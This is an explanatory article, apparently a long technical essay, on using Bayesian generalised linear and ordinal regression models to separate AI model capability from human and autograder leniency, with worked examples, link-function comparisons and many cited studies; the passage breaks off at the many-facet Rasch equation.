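# Bayesian generalised linear models for jointly estimating model capability and grader bias

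## What are the scores, and what is a Bayesian generalised linear model?

A Bayesian generalised linear model, applied to graded evaluations of AI, is a statistical method for estimating from one set of scores both how good each AI model's outputs are and how strict or lenient each grader is. The grader may be a person or another language model. Every score depends on both the output and the grader, so the method gives each its own term in an equation and estimates a range of plausible values for every term. Statisticians also call this equation a model, so here "regression" means the equation and "model" always means the AI system under test.

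### One row per score

The raw material is a table. Each row holds one score, along with the model that produced the output, the item (the question or task), the particular response, and the grader. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, build their examples around a fictional researcher called Florence. In one of them two models each answer 50 questions, and Florence and an autograder (a language model used as a grader) both score all 100 responses from 1 to 10. That makes 200 rows. The first few might look like this, with invented scores:

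| Model | Item | Response | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A-1 | Florence | 8 |
| A | 1 | A-1 | Autograder | 6 |
| B | 1 | B-1 | Florence | 5 |
| B | 1 | B-1 | Autograder | 4 |
| A | 2 | A-2 | Florence | 9 |

The response column is needed when a model answers the same question several times, though it looks redundant in this small example. Without it, an analyst cannot tell whether two scores are for the same answer or for two different answers. The 8 and the 6 in the first two rows are for identical text, so the difference between them can only come from the grading.

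Real tables are less regular. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a public OpenAI dataset with 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 people. The summaries cover 639 articles and come from 19 methods, most of them language models. Each record identifies the summary, the method that produced it and the rater, and gives scores from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including coherence and factual accuracy. Many summaries have scores from only one person, and just 371 have scores from two or more.

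### Autograders and the trouble with a raw average

Human grading is slow and expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, a short account from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says this is why researchers turned to autograders as the number of evaluations grew. For example, *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate research papers, put the cost of grading one submission with OpenAI's o3-mini at about $66, well below the price of an expert. There was also early evidence that autograders could stand in for human graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But agreement on preferences doesn't show that a grader's scores are unbiased, because a grader that marked every answer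 down by two points would still prefer the same answers.

The usual summary of a table like Florence's is the average score per model, which does not distinguish a good model from a lenient grader. Suppose two models are equally good, and a lenient grader gives their responses a 7 on average while a strict one gives them a 5. If the lenient grader marks 80 of the first model's 100 responses and 20 of the second's 100, and the strict grader marks the rest, the averages are 6.6 and 5.4. The 1.2-point gap comes entirely from who marked which responses. Having both graders mark everything would remove the gap, but both averages would still depend on which graders the researcher had picked.

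In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 autograders mark the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and the most generous differed by 219 points on average. Yet their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone who checked only the correlations would have thought the autograders nearly interchangeable. On a second set of essays, in English, the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the autograders as among trained human raters. Students wrote the essays, but the arithmetic is the same when a model writes them.

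The grader can also change while an evaluation is running. Sunkavalli found that switching to a newer autograder from the same family shifted scores by as much as 133 points. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat such shifts as a threat to the validity of the measurement, because the score changes even though the responses have not. A team that upgraded its autograder between testing an old model and a new one could easily mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress or decline.

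Human graders differ in severity too. In the summary data, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found three consistently lenient raters and three who tended to be severe.

Graders can differ in how they rank work as well as in how severe they are. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an autograder with people on 48 pieces of AI-produced office work, 24 of text and 24 of visual material such as slides. On text, the mean scores were close (0.504 from the autograder, 0.476 from people). On visual material, the autograder was much harsher (0.492 against 0.666), and its ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the human one. The samples are tiny, but adding a constant to the autograder's scores cannot correct a reversed ranking, so a regression for grades must allow more than one number per grader.

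### From linear regression to a generalised one

Ordinary linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum:

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

The x's describe the row (which model, which grader), the β's are unknown weights, or coefficients, and the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). This works tolerably when scores can range widely in either direction, but grades usually can't. If the outcome is pass or fail, the equation has to predict the probability of a pass, and nothing keeps a weighted sum between 0 and 1. For example, adding a lenient grader's bonus to a strong model's 95% may well give a predicted pass rate of 107%.

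A generalised linear model (GLM) keeps the weighted sum and changes what surrounds it. The analyst first picks an outcome distribution that suits the scores: for pass or fail, a weighted coin flip. The weighted sum itself now goes by the name of linear predictor. Between the two stands a link function g, which connects the expected score μ to the linear predictor:

g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Ordinary linear regression is the special case with a normal distribution and a link that leaves μ unchanged. Scores from 1 to 10 and counts of mistakes need other distributions and links, but the right-hand side has the same form.

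For pass-or-fail scores, the standard link is the log-odds, also called the logit. If p is the probability of a pass, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 1 to 73%, and 2 to 88%. Negating the log-odds swaps the probabilities of passing and failing, so −1 corresponds to 27%. The probability stays below 100% however large the linear predictor grows.

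Equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Suppose a grader's leniency adds 0.5 to the log-odds that any response passes. This raises the pass rate from 50% to 62% for one model, but only from 95% to 97% for a stronger one. The grader seems to favour the weaker model if we compare percentage points, but the change in log-odds is the same for both, so one coefficient is enough to describe the grader's leniency.

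### Prior, likelihood and posterior

So far nothing is Bayesian. The Bayesian part concerns how the analyst estimates the β's and what comes out at the end.

Before seeing the scores, the analyst gives each unknown coefficient a prior, a probability distribution that says which values are plausible and how plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed scores if the coefficients had some particular set of values. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution of the coefficients after the scores are in:

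posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

In an example with a single unknown, one grader marks ten responses from one model and passes eight. The prior for the log-odds of a pass is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts about 95% of its probability on pass rates between 12% and 88%. The observed pass rate is 80%, a log-odds of 1.39. The posterior peaks at a log-odds of about 0.90, or a pass rate of 71%, because ten responses are not much evidence and the prior pulls the estimate towards 50%. The 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, runs from roughly 45% to 90%. With 80 passes out of 100 and the same prior, the peak moves up to 79% and the interval narrows to roughly 70% to 86%.

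With several models and graders the principle is the same, except that the posterior now covers all the coefficients jointly. This posterior seldom has an explicit formula, so a computer draws samples from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the simplest version, the computer starts from one set of coefficient values, proposes a nearby set, and compares prior times likelihood at the two. It always moves to the new set if the product is higher there, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. If it runs for long enough, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The analyst can then find probabilities by counting draws. If model A's coefficient exceeds model B's in 97% of the draws, the posterior probability that A is better is 97%.

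Dubois and colleagues recommend the Bayesian approach mainly for small or noisy datasets, where the usual confidence intervals often come out too narrow. UK AISI concedes that other approaches are possible. That seems right, because the structure of the regression separates models from graders, and an analyst could also fit that structure by maximum likelihood, which looks for the single set of coefficients that makes the observed scores most probable. The Bayesian version adds a full distribution for every coefficient but requires the analyst to choose priors.

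### Effect coding

"Model A" and "autograder" are names, and a weighted sum needs numbers. Dubois and colleagues use effect coding. For a variable with two levels, one level becomes +1 and the other −1. With the autograder as +1 and the human as −1, and with model A as +1 and model B as −1, the linear predictor is

β₀ + β₁·(grader) + β₂·(model)

Going from human to autograder changes the grader variable by 2, from −1 to +1, so the linear predictor changes by 2β₁. Each coefficient is therefore half the difference between its two levels, and the intercept β₀ is the average over all the combinations. Suppose, for pass-or-fail grades, that β₀ = 1.0, β₁ = −0.3 and β₂ = 0.4:

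| | Human grader | Autograder |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.7 (85%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Model B | 0.9 (71%) | 0.3 (57%) |

Model A leads by 0.8 in log-odds whichever grader is used, and the autograder is 0.6 harsher whichever model it grades. The −0.3 in a table of results is half of that 0.6 gap, so reading it as the whole gap would understate the autograder's severity.

The common alternative, dummy coding, assigns 0 and 1. The intercept then describes one reference combination, such as model B graded by the human, and each coefficient is a full difference from it. With this simple equation, both schemes can give the same predictions. An advantage of effect coding is that no grader or model serves as the baseline. It also extends to more than two graders. Each grader gets a coefficient for its deviation from the average, and the deviations sum to zero.

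### Where the approach comes from

Researchers in educational testing faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in which the log-odds that a person answers an item correctly equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* notes that this has the form of a logistic regression with one coefficient for every person and one for every item. Linacre's University of Chicago dissertation, *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (1989), added a term for the severity of the rater.

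*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) gives an early example of that term's effect. It analysed a certification exam for laboratory technicians in which 15 trained judges marked 287 candidates, with three judges per candidate in varying combinations. Two candidates had raw totals of 25 and 33 out of 45. After adjustment for the severity of their judges, their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 in log-odds units. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.27, so this difference doesn't show that the candidate with 25 points was better. But a pass mark of 30 on the raw totals would have failed that candidate and passed the other, despite their nearly equal estimated abilities.

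Extending this to machines required no new mathematics. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) that established frameworks for automated scoring already treat the machine as another rater whose severity has to be checked.

In July 2025, Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out the Bayesian version for autograders, together with open-source software (HiBayES) for fitting it. Their regression is more flexible than Rasch's. Besides the model, the grader and the item, it can include other properties of a response, such as its length, and it can handle choices between two responses as well as scores. A later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Its abstract describes the quantity of interest as a model's capability or its risk, so the same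 equation can be used in a safety study where graders score how harmful the answers are. The examples in both versions use simulated scores, so they show how to set up the regression and interpret its output, but not how large grader effects are in practice.

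## How does one regression separate a capable model from a lenient grader?

The simplest regression for this purpose adds three terms:

linear predictor = intercept + model effect + grader effect

A grader's effect is positive if the grader is lenient and negative if the grader is severe. A single score cannot separate the model's effect from the grader's, because a 7 could come from a strict grader scoring a good response or a generous grader scoring a weaker one. The regression separates them by comparing scores that share a response or a grader.

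### Cancelling one effect at a time

Suppose graders 1 and 2 both score the same response from model A. If a denotes a model effect and g a grader effect, the two linear predictors are β₀ + a_A + g₁ and β₀ + a_A + g₂, and their difference is g₁ − g₂. The model's effect cancels, as does everything else about the response, such as the difficulty of the question, because both graders read the same text.

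Now suppose grader 1 also scores a response from model B. The linear predictors β₀ + a_A + g₁ and β₀ + a_B + g₁ differ by a_A − a_B, so this time the grader's leniency cancels. One pair of scores is far too noisy to estimate either difference, so the regression needs many pairs. The software looks for values of all the effects that together make the whole table of scores probable. It doesn't perform these subtractions, but they explain why the table can support one set of differences over another. Effect coding then turns the differences into separate numbers by making the effects sum to zero.

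Two graders can be compared even if they never mark the same work, as long as other graders link them. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) studied a practical exam for British physicians in which two examiners watch the same encounter and mark it independently. If examiner A has worked with B, and B with C, the paired marks put A and C on one scale. Such chains linked 1,259 examiners, who had given 142,030 marks to 10,145 candidates. If the examiners at two centres had never mixed, nobody could have compared severity across the centres.

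McManus and colleagues point out that an examiner's average mark can't replace this analysis, because one examiner may have met weaker candidates or harder tasks than another. In their additive regression, examiners accounted for 12% of the variance in the main effects and candidates for 87%. Adjusting for examiner severity would have left the result unchanged for 95.9% of candidates. Another 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing.

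Autograders make the linking easier because each can mark every response. In Sunkavalli's audit, 12 autograders each scored every essay, producing more than 100,000 scores, which would be impractical for a human panel. A mixed evaluation can therefore have autograders mark every response and people mark a subset.

### A worked example with unequal grading

Take pass-or-fail grades, and let model A have log-odds of 1.0 and model B 0.5. The lenient grader adds 1 to the log-odds and the strict grader subtracts 1. Each model gives 1,000 responses, and each response gets one grade. The strict grader marks 80% of A's responses and only 20% of B's, chosen at random, and the lenient grader marks the rest. Rounded to whole responses, the expected numbers of passes are:

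| | Strict grader | Lenient grader | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 176 of 200 (88%) | 576 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Model B | 76 of 200 (38%) | 654 of 800 (82%) | 730 of 1,000 (73%) |

Model A does better under either grader, yet its overall pass rate is 15 percentage points lower because most of its responses went to the strict grader. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

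To see what the regression does with the same table, convert the four pass rates to log-odds:

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader | Lenient minus strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Model B | −0.49 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| A minus B | 0.49 | 0.49 | |

A leads by 0.49 under both graders, which matches the true gap of 0.5 apart from rounding. The graders differ by about 2 on both models, as expected from their effects of +1 and −1. With real data, the gap between the models would differ somewhat from one grader to the other, and the regression would combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Without the grader term, the regression estimates the gap as −0.69, which wrongly puts A behind.

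The fitted regression can also predict each model's pass rate if both graders had marked equal shares. Averaging the predictions over the two graders gives 69% for A and 60% for B. These percentages are easier to report than log-odds, but converting them back gives a gap of only 0.41, because the log-odds of an average pass rate differ from the average of the log-odds. An analysis without the grader term would therefore understate the log-odds gap even with equal shares.

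The regression removes the bias caused by splitting the grading unequally, but the unequal split still makes the estimate less precise. With priors weak enough to ignore, the 95% credible interval for the gap runs from about 0.23 to 0.75. An equal split would have given the same precision with about three-fifths as many grades.

The regression can separate capability from leniency in this example, even though no response has two grades, because each grader marked both models and responses were assigned to graders at random. If the strict grader had received the harder questions, the estimate of that grader's severity would have included some of the questions' difficulty. Having both graders mark some of the same responses would guard against this, as would adding a term for each question to the regression.

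The example also assumes that A's lead is the same under both graders. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch's approach to language models as graders, calls this property invariance. Additive equations of this kind guarantee it mathematically, but real graders may not fit the equation. In the Rasch tradition, analysts should treat a poor fit as a finding about the items, the graders or the quality being measured, and should not adjust the equation to remove it. Dubois and colleagues would instead add a term and check whether the fit improves. Either way, an evaluator should check A's lead under each grader before reporting a single number.

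### How much a constant per grader can correct

I made the graders in that example very different, and with more similar graders the correction can be useless or worse. <br>

Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated clinical exams in which they knew every student's true score. Examiners at different sites marked different students, but examiners from all sites also scored a few videoed performances, which linked the sites. In some conditions the stricter examiners had the abler students, so the two schools had the same average score despite a real difference between them. With the largest difference between schools, 20% of the scale, adjustment cut the error by up to 71% and brought up to 93% of students closer to their true scores. With no difference between schools, adjustment barely helped and sometimes did harm, presumably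 because the severity estimates were noisy. A prior that pulls small grader effects towards zero should limit the harm, but they did not test one.

A constant offset per grader also leaves much of the disagreement uncorrected. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) fitted a Bayesian additive regression to about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's offset and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for the remainder, so subtracting the offsets removes only about a sixth of the variance that comes from reviewers. Autograders may gain more from the correction, since severity was the dominant grader effect in Sunkavalli's audit.

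### Two demonstrations on simulated scores

Dubois and colleagues introduce the additive regression in two steps, both with simulated scores. In the first, Florence and her autograder each score the same 100 responses from 1 to 10, and she wants to know how their scores compare. The regression has only a grader term:

score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β₁·X_grader

Here φ is the linear predictor, and c is the cutpoints that divide its scale into the ten scores. With effect coding, 2β₁ is the autograder's linear predictor minus the human's. The estimate of 2β₁ was negative, and its 95% credible interval excluded zero. The regression also predicted scores clearly better than one without the grader term. Dubois and colleagues concluded that the autograder was systematically harsher than Florence.

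A real difference between graders can be too small to matter. One suggested rule is to treat effects between about −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds as negligible, and to consider the graders practically equivalent if the whole credible interval for the grader coefficient, β₁, lies in that range. But β₁ is half the gap between the graders, so they could differ by almost 0.36 and still count as equivalent. It seems safer to apply the range to the full gap, 2β₁.

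In the second demonstration, models A and B each supply 50 of the 100 responses, and the equation has one more term:

φ = β₀ + β₁·X_grader + β₂·X_model

Likewise, 2β₂ is A's lead over B on the same scale. *Skewed Score Analysis*, HiBayES's guide to these examples, adds the model term by putting one more name in a list of effects. The estimate of 2β₁ was again negative, the estimate of 2β₂ was positive, and both credible intervals excluded zero. Dubois and colleagues concluded that Florence could choose model A and meanwhile work on the autograder's harshness.

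The demonstration shows how one fit can answer both questions, but it is an easy case. Both graders scored every response, so their severity affected A and B equally and could not have caused a reversal like the one in the worked example. The equation also has no term for an autograder that favours one model, so any such bias would end up partly in 2β₂. Two scores of the same response are not independent evidence about the model, which affects how far to trust the interval widths.

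### What joint estimation adds to checking the grader first

The usual alternative is to compare the autograder with human graders on a pilot set, then use it, perhaps with a correction, in the main evaluation. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that checking the grader typically takes a separate experiment. A joint regression can estimate both the grader's bias and the model's capability from the evaluation's own scores, though it still needs human grades for some of the responses.

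The larger gain is in estimating uncertainty. Suppose a pilot study finds that the autograder is 0.6 log-odds harsher than human graders, with a standard error of 0.2. In the main evaluation, model A scores 1.1 log-odds under the autograder, with a standard error of 0.1. Adding back the 0.6 gives 1.7, or a pass rate of 85% by human standards. A team that treats the 0.6 as exact will report a 95% interval of 82% to 87%. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, and the interval should be 78% to 89%.

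In a joint posterior, the spread of the model's capability across draws automatically includes uncertainty about the autograder's severity. Each draw contains a value for severity and a value for capability that together fit the scores. In draws where the autograder is harsher, the model's capability by human standards is higher, because the same scores then imply better responses.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend Bayesian inference for the same reason when a medical test has uncertain error rates. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) reanalyses a survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive. It widens the 95% interval for the infection rate from the original researchers' 0.7% to 1.8% to a range of 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's accuracy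 to vary between laboratories.

More autograding cannot remove this uncertainty. In the example above, a million extra autograder scores would shrink the 0.1 to almost nothing and leave the 0.2 unchanged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same limit for a non-Bayesian two-stage method. In one of their cases, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled responses, however many the autograder marks. A two-stage method can therefore account for uncertainty about the grader if the analyst includes it in the formula, as theirs does. The advantage of joint estimation is over the common practice of validating a grader and then ignoring the uncertainty in that validation.

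Uncertainty about an autograder's severity may not matter when comparing two models. If the same autograder marks both, its severity cancels from the difference, provided it treats both models alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well autograders told right answers from wrong ones, as the share of right answers they accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. On biology questions, the autograder Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, barely above chance. Reusing one model's validation data for the other produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A joint regression with a single constant per grader makes a similar assumption, so it needs human grades for both models and an additional term to detect the problem.

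## Which link function suits which kind of score?

The form of the grades decides which outcome distribution and link turn the linear predictor, φ, into a score.

| Kind of score | Outcome distribution | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Weighted coin flip | logit P(pass) = φ |
| Fine-grained score, far from its limits | Normal | expected score = φ |
| Percentage from 0 to 100 | Beta | logit(expected share) = φ |
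| Count of mistakes | Poisson | log(expected count) = φ |
| Rubric score | Ordered categories | logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ, or log(P_k/P_(k−1)) = φ − τ_k |
| Choice between responses A and B | Weighted coin flip | logit P(A preferred) = φ_A − φ_B |

When the score is a count of mistakes, a higher φ means a worse response. The log link makes a grader's effect multiplicative, so a strict grader might find 1.5 times as many mistakes as a lenient one in any response.

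### Pass or fail

The logit and probit links are both common for pass-or-fail grades. Both can be derived by assuming that the grader forms an impression of the response, equal to φ plus random error, and passes the response if the impression is above zero. Errors from a logistic distribution give the logit link. Errors from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 give the probit link, P(pass) = Φ(φ), where Φ(φ) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of φ. The logistic distribution is wider (its standard deviation is about 1.8), so logit coefficients are larger, usually by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. The two links predict nearly the same pass rates except near 0% and 100%.

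Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives a mathematical reason to prefer the logit. The link must be the logit if the chance of a pass depends only on a model's ability minus an item's difficulty, and if a model's total number of passes holds all the information the grades contain about its ability. Ranking models by total passes alone relies on the second condition, which people usually haven't checked.

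### Why the link matters for claims of bias

Suppose human graders pass 98% of model A's responses and 50% of model B's, and an autograder is more severe than they are by exactly 1 log-odds for both models:

| | Human graders | Autograder | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Model B | 50% | 27% | 23 points |

An ordinary linear regression on these pass rates would give A a 20-point advantage under the autograder, which looks like favouritism if A and the autograder come from the same company. Conversely, an autograder that took 10 points off every model's pass rate would look equally severe on every model in percentages, but its severity in log-odds would be 1.9 for A and 0.4 for B.

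Using log-odds does not show which description is right. Under a probit link, the drops in the table are 0.43 for A and 0.62 for B, so a little apparent favouritism remains. With two models and two graders, any interaction that does not reverse a ranking disappears under some increasing link function. If the autograder ranks A above B and people rank B above A, no increasing link function can remove the disagreement.

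Data on more models give more information about the link. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test for tables of models and items. The analyst has each model answer each item many times to estimate its pass rate on that item, then fits an additive regression whose link can be any increasing curve. Any misfit beyond sampling error must come from interactions between models and items. The same test should work for models and graders. Without it, a claim of self-preference deserves little confidence if the effect appears in percentages but vanishes in log-odds.

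### Fine-grained scores

The identity link, used in ordinary linear regression, suits scores that take many values and rarely reach either end of the scale. With this link, a grader's severity is measured in points.

Sunkavalli's essay audit uses a 0-to-1000 scale, but each total is the sum of five scores that each take one of six values, so only 26 totals are possible. The audit reports each autograder's severity in both points and log-odds. For all 12 autograders, one unit of log-odds corresponds to 78 to 82 points, so an identity link would have given almost the same results for average severity.

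But a grader's average severity can hide changes with essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, all 11 autograders tested became harsher, relative to a human rater, as the essays improved. A third set showed no such pattern, and a set of long narratives showed the reverse. Sunkavalli concludes that subtracting a fixed number of points cannot always correct an autograder. Part of the increasing harshness may arise because a severe grader cannot take many points off an essay near the bottom of the scale. A constant severity on the log-odds scale would allow for this limit.

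Graders may also use only a few of the values on a long scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), autograders marked Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps. On 15 essays that several graders marked, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 or 7.5. Its average over a larger set of 150 scores was 5.03, though it almost never gave a mark near 5. A normal distribution centred there would put much of its probability on scores that hardly occur, so it's worth plotting the scores before choosing this link.

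An analyst also cannot safely merge scores from different scales by stretching them to the same range. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed the numbers on the autograders' scale but kept the meaning of the instructions the same. After rescaling, one shifted range of numbers lowered scores by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and by 5.6 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. A regression that combines two scales therefore needs separate terms for each.

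*Analyzing LLM Evaluations* (Kuhn and Couch, 2025) suggests beta regression for scores between 0% and 100%, which keeps predictions within those limits. The beta distribution excludes scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so an evaluation with many perfect scores needs an extra term for them.

### Rubric scores and the cumulative logit

In the rubric that Dubois and colleagues give Florence, a 5 means the response mentions key concepts but lacks depth, and a 10 means deep understanding. These descriptions put the scores in order but don't make the steps between them equal.

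The cumulative logit keeps the order and estimates the steps. It extends the picture for pass-or-fail grades, with several boundaries in place of one. The grader's impression is again φ plus logistic error, and cutpoints c₁ < c₂ < … divide the scale of impressions into scores. An impression between c₅ and c₆ becomes a 6. The probability of a score of j or below is then

logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

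and the probability of exactly j is P(score ≤ j) − P(score ≤ j−1). The minus sign before φ means that a higher φ makes low scores less likely.

Dubois and colleagues' fitted cutpoints include c₅ = −0.20 and c₆ = 1.29. At φ = 0, the log-odds of a score of 6 or below are 1.29, which is a probability of 78%, so 22% of scores are above 6. Raising φ to 1 reduces the log-odds to 0.29 and the probability to 57%:

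| Score | φ = 0 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or below | 45% | 23% |
| Exactly 6 | 33% | 34% |
| Above 6 | 22% | 43% |

The share of 6s barely changes, because about as many responses move up out of that category as move into it from below.

Dubois and colleagues list ten cutpoints for a scale from 1 to 10, which needs only nine, one between each pair of neighbouring scores. Their labels put c₆ between 5 and 6, but their formula, with scores starting at 1, puts it between 6 and 7. The table above follows the formula. If the labels are right, the bottom row instead gives the chance of a 6 or better. Ten cutpoints would suit a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 categories and is the default in the software that accompanies *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a method for deciding when an evaluation has enough data.

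Adding the same amount to the intercept β₀ and to every cutpoint changes no probability, so the scores alone cannot determine both. The tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) leaves the intercept out. Dubois and colleagues keep it and use the priors to constrain the cutpoints.

### What uneven cutpoints reveal about a rubric

In Dubois and colleagues' simulated example, the gaps between neighbouring cutpoints range from 0.62, near the top of the scale, to 1.82, between c₆ and c₇. A response has to improve about three times as much to cross the widest gap as the narrowest. An extra point from an autograder is therefore equivalent to a larger improvement in some parts of the scale than in others.

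A wide gap between cutpoints means that responses of quite different quality receive the same score. The rubric may lack a level there, the next level may require a much better response, or graders may avoid the neighbouring scores. A narrow gap may mean that two descriptions are nearly redundant. An evaluator can't tell from the cutpoints which explanation is right, so someone has to reread the rubric alongside some responses. Florence could add intermediate scores where the gaps are widest.

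These gaps are measured relative to the random error in grading, so if graders became more consistent, every gap would widen even with the same rubric. Comparing gaps within one fit is therefore safer than comparing them between groups of graders.

### Treating rubric scores as evenly spaced numbers

Most analysts simply average the scores. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordered categories treated them as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce differences where none exist, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several such ratings does not prevent these errors.

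A reversal can happen, for example, on a 1-to-5 rubric with cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and normal errors. Suppose model C's responses have a mean of 4.5 on the underlying scale and a standard deviation of 0.5, while model D's have a higher mean, 5.0, but a standard deviation of 2.5. C's average score is then 4.48 and D's is 4.07. D gets the top score more often (58% against 50%), but it also gets a 1 about 8% of the time. Because the rubric stops at 5, D's best responses cannot make up for its worst ones in the average.

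If two models have the same spread and face the same cutpoints, the one with the higher underlying mean always has the higher expected score. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) therefore seem to overstate the problem when they warn, in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, that leaderboards routinely cause such reversals by treating ordered scores as evenly spaced. Ordinal regression is not a complete remedy. The standard cumulative logit has one spread for all models, and it would also put C ahead in this example. Recovering the order of the underlying means requires a separate spread for each model.

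It is also debatable whether the underlying mean is the right thing to compare. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) describes two films whose star ratings put them in one order under a t-test and the opposite order under an ordered probit regression. A reader commented that he would still choose the film the ordered probit ranked lower. Kruschke replied that the spread matters as well as the mean when judging quality. For a model that gives medical advice, a failure rate of 8% may matter more than a higher mean.

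For grader bias, the larger danger is probably in the interactions, where Liddell and Kruschke found the same false alarms, misses and reversals. This matters because self-preference is an interaction.

### Proportional odds

The basic cumulative logit uses the same coefficient for an effect at every cutpoint. In the worked example, raising φ by 1 multiplies both the odds of a score above 5 and the odds of a score above 6 by 2.72. This is the proportional-odds assumption.

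Kuhn and Couch fitted such a regression to real grades. Three models each answered 25 questions about the programming language R three times, and each answer was incorrect, partially correct or correct. Claude 4 Sonnet came out 0.55 log-odds above GPT-4.1, with a 90% credible interval from −0.09 to 1.20 and a 92.3% probability of being better. Under proportional odds, this means Claude had about 1.7 times GPT's odds of an answer that was at least partially correct, and also about 1.7 times its odds of a fully correct one. (Their slides write the equation for P(score ≥ c) and subtract the effects, which would make a positive coefficient a bad sign. Their software uses P(score ≤ c), so positive means better.)

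A grader who marks normally but almost never awards a 10 violates the assumption. One check is to fit a separate logistic regression at each boundary (above 1 or not, above 2 or not, and so on) and see whether a grader's coefficient is roughly the same at each one.

When a grader's leniency shifts some cutpoints more than others, giving each cutpoint its own coefficient can produce negative probabilities in a cumulative regression. Suppose leniency lowers c₆ by 2 and leaves c₅ alone. At φ = 0, the probability of a 6 or below falls to 33% while the probability of a 5 or below stays at 45%, so the probability of exactly 6 is −12%. Bürkner and Vuorre therefore recommend other ordinal regressions for effects that vary by category.

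One alternative is the sequential regression, which assumes that a response must reach a score of 2 before it can reach 3. This could suit a rubric whose levels each require everything in the level below. Another is the adjacent-category regression, which compares neighbouring scores. Bürkner and Vuorre applied it to a survey about funding stem-cell research. Religious liberals differed clearly from moderates only in preferring "definitely fund" to "probably fund", but letting the effects vary between pairs of neighbouring answers hardly improved the fit.

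An analyst can also keep the cumulative logit and relax another assumption. Bürkner and Vuorre let the spread differ between groups, which addresses the problem with models C and D. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, give each wording of the autograder's prompt its own cutpoints and its own slope, which measures how sharply scores respond to quality. They also point out that an autograder that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale provides data for two cutpoints instead of four, so its cutpoints are not comparable with those of an autograder that uses the whole scale. Cutpoints for each grader raise the same problem, and they belong with the other grader-specific biases.

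### The many-facet Rasch equation

Work in the Rasch tradition uses the adjacent-category logit. *Rating the Raters* writes the many-facet equation, in slightly simplified notation, as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

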